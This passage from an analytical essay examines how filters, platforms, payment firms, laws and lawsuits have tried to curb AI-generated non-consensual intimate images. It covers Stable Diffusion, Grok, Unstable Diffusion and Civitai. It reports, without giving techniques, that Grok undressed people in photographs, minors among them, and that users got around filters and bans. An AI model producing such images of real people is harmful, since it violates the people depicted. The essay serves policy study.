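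Kamachee and colleagues reply that safeguards can reduce harm even if some people evade them. They point to online piracy, where removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14% even though determined users could still find the files. Many people who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill, and some of them would give up if making it became harder.

The comparison supports removing links and models from popular sites better than it supports filtering by a single developer. Search engines made nearly all pirated copies harder to find at once, whereas Stability AI made one model less useful while a good substitute remained easy to get. Many casual users also don't run a model themselves. They upload a photograph to a "nudify" website, whose operator has done the technical work. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count of 34 such services that drew more than 24 million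 visitors in September 2023. Making a model harder to misuse creates extra work for those operators, who have a financial reason to do it.

Friction is also least likely to work against the offenders Mostaque gave as his reason for the filter. Creţu and colleagues describe people who seek CSAM as highly motivated, already willing to break the law and likely to share costs, and they doubt that small barriers would stop them. A schoolboy who wants to humiliate a classmate is easier to deter. Filtering sexual images is therefore easier to justify as a modest protection against NCII than as a solution to CSAM.

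The futility argument gets weaker with time if developers keep filtering. Users eventually want better pictures than an old model can make, and old models become less attractive if every good new one is hard to use for sexual images. Version 1.5's millions of monthly downloads suggest that this takes years. It also requires most leading developers to filter, and any one of them can undo the effect by releasing a good unfiltered model.

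### Marginal risk and the benefits of openness

Whether filtering is worth its drawbacks depends on how much harm an open model adds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing this. An analyst should identify the threat, describe the risk that exists without open models, describe the defences that exist without them, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily society could defend against it, and state the remaining uncertainties.

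Kapoor and colleagues then applied the steps to NCII themselves and found "considerable marginal risk". People had long forged nudes with Photoshop, and an earlier bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models added the ability to fine-tune on a chosen person and share the fine-tuned model with people who have no expertise. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was not feasible to stop the spread of general image models, many of which run on a laptop or phone, but they considered a crackdown on models tailored for NCII feasible and warranted.

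How much a release adds depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with Photoshop, the release of version 1 in August 2022 added a great deal. An unfiltered version 2 would have added much less three months later, because version 1 was already out. Each new release looks nearly harmless next to the one before, so a developer could use this test to excuse almost any release except the first, even if the series as a whole does serious damage.

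Kapoor and colleagues also list benefits of openness, including competition, innovation, scientific research and scrutiny by outsiders. Abdalla and colleagues' research depended on openness, since they could not have tested resistance to retraining without a model whose weights they could change. Openness also spreads the power to decide what a model may do, which is close to what Unstable Diffusion's supporters wanted. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps do not weigh these benefits against the risks. But apart from limiting that power to decide, filtering takes away fairly little of these benefits, since the weights of version 2 were as open as those of version 1.

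### Grok and the limits of closed weights

Keeping the weights private does not prevent abuse if the company fails to use the control this gives it. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, runs on closed weights and is built into his social network X. According to Virginia's lawsuit, Grok's image generation and editing features reached all users in December 2025 (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Users soon found they could ask it to undress people in photographs. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate of 7,751 sexualised images in the peak hour. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, writes of millions of non-consensual images of adults and minors, and says the companies took weeks to get the problem under control.

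Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users and marketed a "spicy mode" for nudity. The company responsible for Grok says it tightened its protections promptly after "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

In November 2025, a few weeks before the abuse began, Kamachee and colleagues measured how often Grok's video generator appeared in Reddit search results. Its share of NSFW results was only 0.58 times its share of SFW results. That ratio was well below the one for Wan, the leading open model, so Grok looked safer by that measure. The measurement could not reflect the effect of a new editing feature that made the tool available to everyone on X. OpenAI had guarded DALL-E 2, also a closed model, much more carefully and had filtered its training data.

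Because Grok's weights were closed, its owner could change the system for every user at once, even though it acted late. Stability AI could not do this with version 1, whose weights were public. By the time it filtered version 2, only the sites that hosted the earlier model and the companies that processed their payments could still restrict its use.

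## What pressure from platforms, payment firms and courts achieved

In December 2022, Kickstarter removed Unstable Diffusion's campaign to fund a new model. The campaign ran from 9 to 21 December, according to Business Insider's *An AI porn lobby group had its fundraising campaign booted off Kickstarter*. It passed its $25,000 goal within a day, according to Plisio's *Unstable Diffusion AI*. Plisio's claims need some caution because it sells cryptocurrency payment services and stands to gain when card companies drop a site. CBR gives the final total as $56,177 from 867 backers, or about $65 each.

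Artists objected almost at once. On 11 December, Sarah Andersen accused Kickstarter of "enabling blatant theft" and of funding a tool that could make non-consensual pornography, according to Kotaku Australia. *Kickstarter Boots AI-Generated Art Projects* quotes another critic, who remarked sarcastically that he was sure the creators of some 20 million training images had all consented. The theft and pornography complaints concern different groups: people whose pictures are used to train the model, and people whose likenesses appear in its output.

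Kickstarter suspended the campaign on 21 December. Kickstarter collects pledges only when a campaign runs to its end, so it never charged the backers and had no money to refund, contrary to some reports.

### What Kickstarter objected to

The closest thing to an explanation is Kickstarter's *Our Current Thinking on the Use of AI-Generated Image Software*, which its chief executive, Everette Taylor, published the same day. Taylor mentioned neither Unstable Diffusion nor adult content. He wrote that the company was considering whether a project copies or mimics an artist's work, including when the work appears only in the training data, without its creator's consent. The company was also considering whether a project exploits a particular community or puts anyone "at risk of harm".

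Taylor added that Kickstarter had to consider the intention behind a project, "sometimes beyond their purpose as stated on our platform". This fits the campaign page, which avoided saying explicitly what the model was for, and Kotaku read his remarks about harm as a response to criticism of the group. But he presented both points as matters under consideration and said that later decisions might differ. His statement therefore doesn't establish which rule, if any, the group had broken.

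Kickstarter's notice to backers was no more specific. The forum user darjr posted a copy in *Kickstarter Bans AI Art project*. It cancels a $30 pledge and lists the company's general grounds for suspension. Kickstarter may suspend a project when there is strong evidence that it misrepresents itself or violates "the letter or spirit" of the rules, and in some cases over an intellectual property dispute. Any of these grounds could apply here. Kickstarter declined to discuss the decision with Business Insider, saying only that it had not banned all AI art.

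Arman Chaudhry, the group's chief executive, blamed "a loud subset of artists". He was probably right that the protests mattered, since Taylor wrote that Kickstarter had read feedback on social media and consulted its advisory council over the previous several days. Kickstarter's published statements don't show whether it was more worried about the artists or about victims of non-consensual intimate imagery.

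Only the artists' complaint became a detailed rule. Under Kickstarter's *Introducing Our AI Policy* (2023), which took effect that August, anyone raising money for an AI tool had to disclose the training data and explain how its sources handled consent and credit. Kickstarter was unlikely to accept a project whose sources had no opt-in or opt-out process. Unstable Diffusion's plan to train on millions of pictures from art sites would probably have struggled to meet that standard.

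The policy would help someone who appears in a forged nude much less. It concerns consent from the owners of works, and a photographer can agree to the use of a portrait without the sitter knowing.

### The group's business after the suspension

The group started collecting money through its own website. Soon after the suspension, Chaudhry told Business Insider that it had already received $30,000 in "pre-donations" and would launch another campaign on 10 January. Plisio puts the total from direct donations and Patreon, a site where supporters pay creators monthly, at about $26,000. Chaudhry had an incentive to make the setback look small, and Plisio doesn't explain how it reached its total, but by either figure the group recovered roughly half of what it had lost.

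Patreon also reportedly removed the group, but Plisio, citing the tracking site Graphtreon, lists the group's Patreon page as active in April 2026, with 149 patrons paying a total of about $1,998 a month. That is about 20% below the peak of late 2022. If the listing is right, any removal was temporary.

The larger change was a paid web service. According to Plisio, it offers four models fine-tuned on more than 30 million adult images, with subscriptions costing $14.99 to $59.99 a month. The group does not disclose how many people subscribe, but about 310 customers paying the lowest price would bring in as much in a year as the suspended Kickstarter campaign had raised. Losing that money was a setback for a volunteer project with no other large source of income, but the sum was too small to keep a subscription business from starting.

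The suspension also did not stop the community from growing. Plisio reports about 50,000 members on the Discord server in mid-November 2022 and more than 97,000 six weeks later. Publicity from the dispute may have helped, although the server had been growing quickly before it. Feeld's undated essay *Synthetic Horrors* gives a later figure of over 400,000. Membership is a poor measure of activity, since many people join a server and never post, and it does not show how many of the images depicted real people.

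The campaign promised an open-source model that anyone could download, but the group's later business sells access to models on a website. This is arguably safer, because if the group keeps the weights private, it can refuse a request or close an account. The suspension may have had little to do with the change, since a company that sells access already has a good reason not to give its models away.

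### Why a hosted service is easier to control

Plisio says the standing policy for services of this kind is to reject prompts for images of minors or non-consenting people and then check the finished pictures, but that enforcement depends on the operator and many operators do little. The policy is also easier to apply to celebrities, whose names a filter can list, than to private individuals such as a user's colleagues or classmates.

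Even a careless operator depends on other companies for servers, a domain name and usually card processing. Any of these suppliers can demand better moderation or stop serving it. Someone who has downloaded Stable Diffusion needs only a computer to run it, which is why Feeld calls such software "ungovernable".

Stability AI can also do little by changing its terms of use. Plisio reports that the company revised its acceptable use policy in July 2025 to forbid explicit images, but that the change does not apply retroactively to version 1.5 or SDXL. Most makers of sexual images still rely on those models.

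Platforms still have some influence over people who run a model at home, because those people often want help or customers. Feeld describes Unstable Diffusion's Discord server as part art gallery and part research laboratory, where members discuss how to get better results. Discord could close the server, and newcomers would then have to learn elsewhere. The effect might be brief, since the group had moved to Discord after Reddit banned its first forum.

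Sellers are more exposed to this pressure. 404 Media's *How Makers of Nonconsensual AI Porn Make a Living on Patreon* describes a creator called "aesthetic illusions" who earned enough from subscriptions to quit a day job. The creator was planning to upgrade to SDXL while waiting for the next open model. Patreon could cut off the creator's income, though not access to the software. But such accounts were difficult to detect because they looked harmless on Patreon and advertised their thousands of non-consensual images on Telegram.

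### Civitai's suppliers and the models of real people

Civitai, the model-sharing site, has come under pressure from two kinds of supplier. The first was its cloud computing provider, OctoML. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, OctoML ended the relationship after 404 Media revealed that people were using Civitai to make images that "could be categorized as child pornography". Both companies introduced new measures against abuse. Civitai also began looking for another provider and told its millions of users to complain to OctoML.

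Civitai's card processor withdrew on 23 May 2025. Plisio attributes the decision to the site's NSFW content and says that Civitai switched to cryptocurrency. Customers could no longer pay by card, but the site stayed open.

That same month Civitai banned models of real people. The ban suited the problem of NCII much better than most earlier safeguards. Stable Diffusion's safety checker and the filter for version 2 had both targeted nudity, which is lawful in most pictures of adults, whereas Civitai's ban targeted fine-tuned models that reproduce a particular person's face and body. It still allowed models of fictional adults. The payment dispute is a likely reason for the timing, though a new US law on intimate images was enacted the same month and would also have given Civitai a reason to act.

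Users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models. The ban may still have made them harder for casual visitors to find. Without the number of models that Civitai removed, it is unclear whether 5,000 was most of them or a small share.

News reports are good evidence that a site lost a supplier or that banned files reappeared, but much weaker evidence about the total amount of abuse. A count of re-uploaded models leaves out people who gave up and people who had already saved a copy. Reporters also tend to cover interventions with visible results, so less visible successes and failures go unrecorded.

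A better test would track something closer to the harm, such as victims' reports or visits to "nudify" sites, for some months before and after a ban. Even that would be hard to interpret, because image models were improving and gaining users throughout this period. Abuse could rise after a ban and still be lower than it would have been without one.

### The cost to lawful adult work

Civitai's loss of its card processor bears a fairly loose resemblance to what happened to Unstable Diffusion in 2022, though Plisio calls it the same pattern on a larger scale. Taylor had asked about consent and harm, whereas payment firms often object to sexual content of any kind. Stripe, which processes Kickstarter's payments, said, "We do not support adult content." Graphic Policy's *Kickstarter Attacks Adult Comics While Updating its Rules* (2026) takes that quotation from coverage of a 2025 campaign in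 which pressure on payment firms led the game stores Steam and Itch to remove thousands of titles.

In March 2026, according to the comics writer and artist Mike Wolfer, Kickstarter began warning creators that Stripe would review any project with adult content and could shut it down while it was live or after it had met its goal. On 12 May Kickstarter published new rules that banned photographs and illustrations of sex acts, and most nudity, including bare buttocks and see-through clothing. The rules made exceptions for nudity in a scientific, educational or documentary style and for "spicy" literature, including comic books.

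That last exception did not reassure comics creators. Luis Torres lost his campaign for the comic *Pyro Vixen #1* with 17 days to go, after 198 people had pledged $10,592. Bleeding Cool's *Kickstarter Starts Suspending Crowdfunders Over Content, Blames Stripe* reports that Kickstarter blamed its payment processor. Graphic Policy strongly opposed the rules. It thought they were vague enough to invite inconsistent enforcement and feared they would hurt LGBT comics.

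Kickstarter later reversed the changes. While they lasted, they affected many people who had nothing to do with forged images. A comic about invented adults has no victim of the kind Andersen had in mind, but it could still break the rules because of what its pages showed. An AI tool that puts real people's faces on other bodies might show nothing explicit in its campaign. Kickstarter's 2022 questions were vague but came closer to distinguishing that kind of tool from that kind of comic.

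A payment firm has some reason to prefer the broader rule. Checking whether a picture contains nudity is easier than finding out who posed for it and what they agreed to, and the firm doesn't bear the losses of the artists it turns away. Stripe also deals with Kickstarter as a whole, so one company's low tolerance for risk can become the policy for every creator on the site. Payment pressure is therefore powerful against abuse when a processor asks for something specific, such as a ban on models of real people. When a processor objects to adult content in general, lawful creators are likely to be the easiest to remove because they work openly under their own names.

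### Laws and lawsuits

Legislators can define the harm more precisely than a payment firm does. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became US federal law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Because consent is the central test, the act in principle does not restrict lawful adult work. However, it deals with publication, so it does not cover a person who forges a nude and shows nobody, and it places no duty on the developer whose model made the forgery possible.

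A lawsuit in California is testing whether developers themselves should pay. CyberScoop reports that three women sued Elon Musk's AI company in March 2026 over sexual images made with Grok. In July their lawyers added two plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI. According to Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, the complaint alleges that Stability AI trained its open-weight models on CSAM and released them without adequate safeguards, and that other companies then built "nudify" apps on them. The case was still at the amended-complaint stage in July, so these allegations were unproven. Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, did not respond to a request for comment from NPR (2026).

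The allegation about training data has some outside support. Plisio notes that the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 verified abuse images in LAION-5B in December 2023, and that LAION released a cleaned version the following August. The cleaned version does not change models that developers had already trained. But the images may have made little difference to what those models can produce, because, as Mostaque had argued, a model can make CSAM without having trained on any.

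The plaintiffs rely on that point. Lieff Cabraser says both companies knew that models able to make explicit deepfakes of adults would be "equally capable" of making CSAM. Mostaque's remark could help show that Stability AI understood the danger. But he made it three months after the release of version 1, so it is better evidence of what Stability AI knew when it published later models than of what it knew at the start.

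Causation may be harder to prove against Stability AI than against the maker of Grok. NPR reports that the stepfather of one new plaintiff, Jane Doe 4, allegedly used Grok to make images of her. Her lawyer says the police told her that he chose it because it responded more readily to his prompts than other AI models. If that is accurate, the other services' refusals had some effect, but he needed only one permissive service. In her case a company ran the model, received the requests and returned the pictures. With a "nudify" app built on Stable Diffusion, someone else adapted the model and ran the service, and Stability AI may never have known about the app. The plaintiffs will presumably answer that such apps were a foreseeable result of publishing the weights.

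Minnesota has a new law banning apps that let users create explicit deepfakes, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026). An app's operator is a more natural target than a teenager running a model at home, since the operator advertises for customers and has revenue to lose. But operators can move abroad or change names, which is harder for a company such as Stability AI that has investors and a known address. A judgment against Stability AI would also give other developers a financial reason to take more care before publishing a model.
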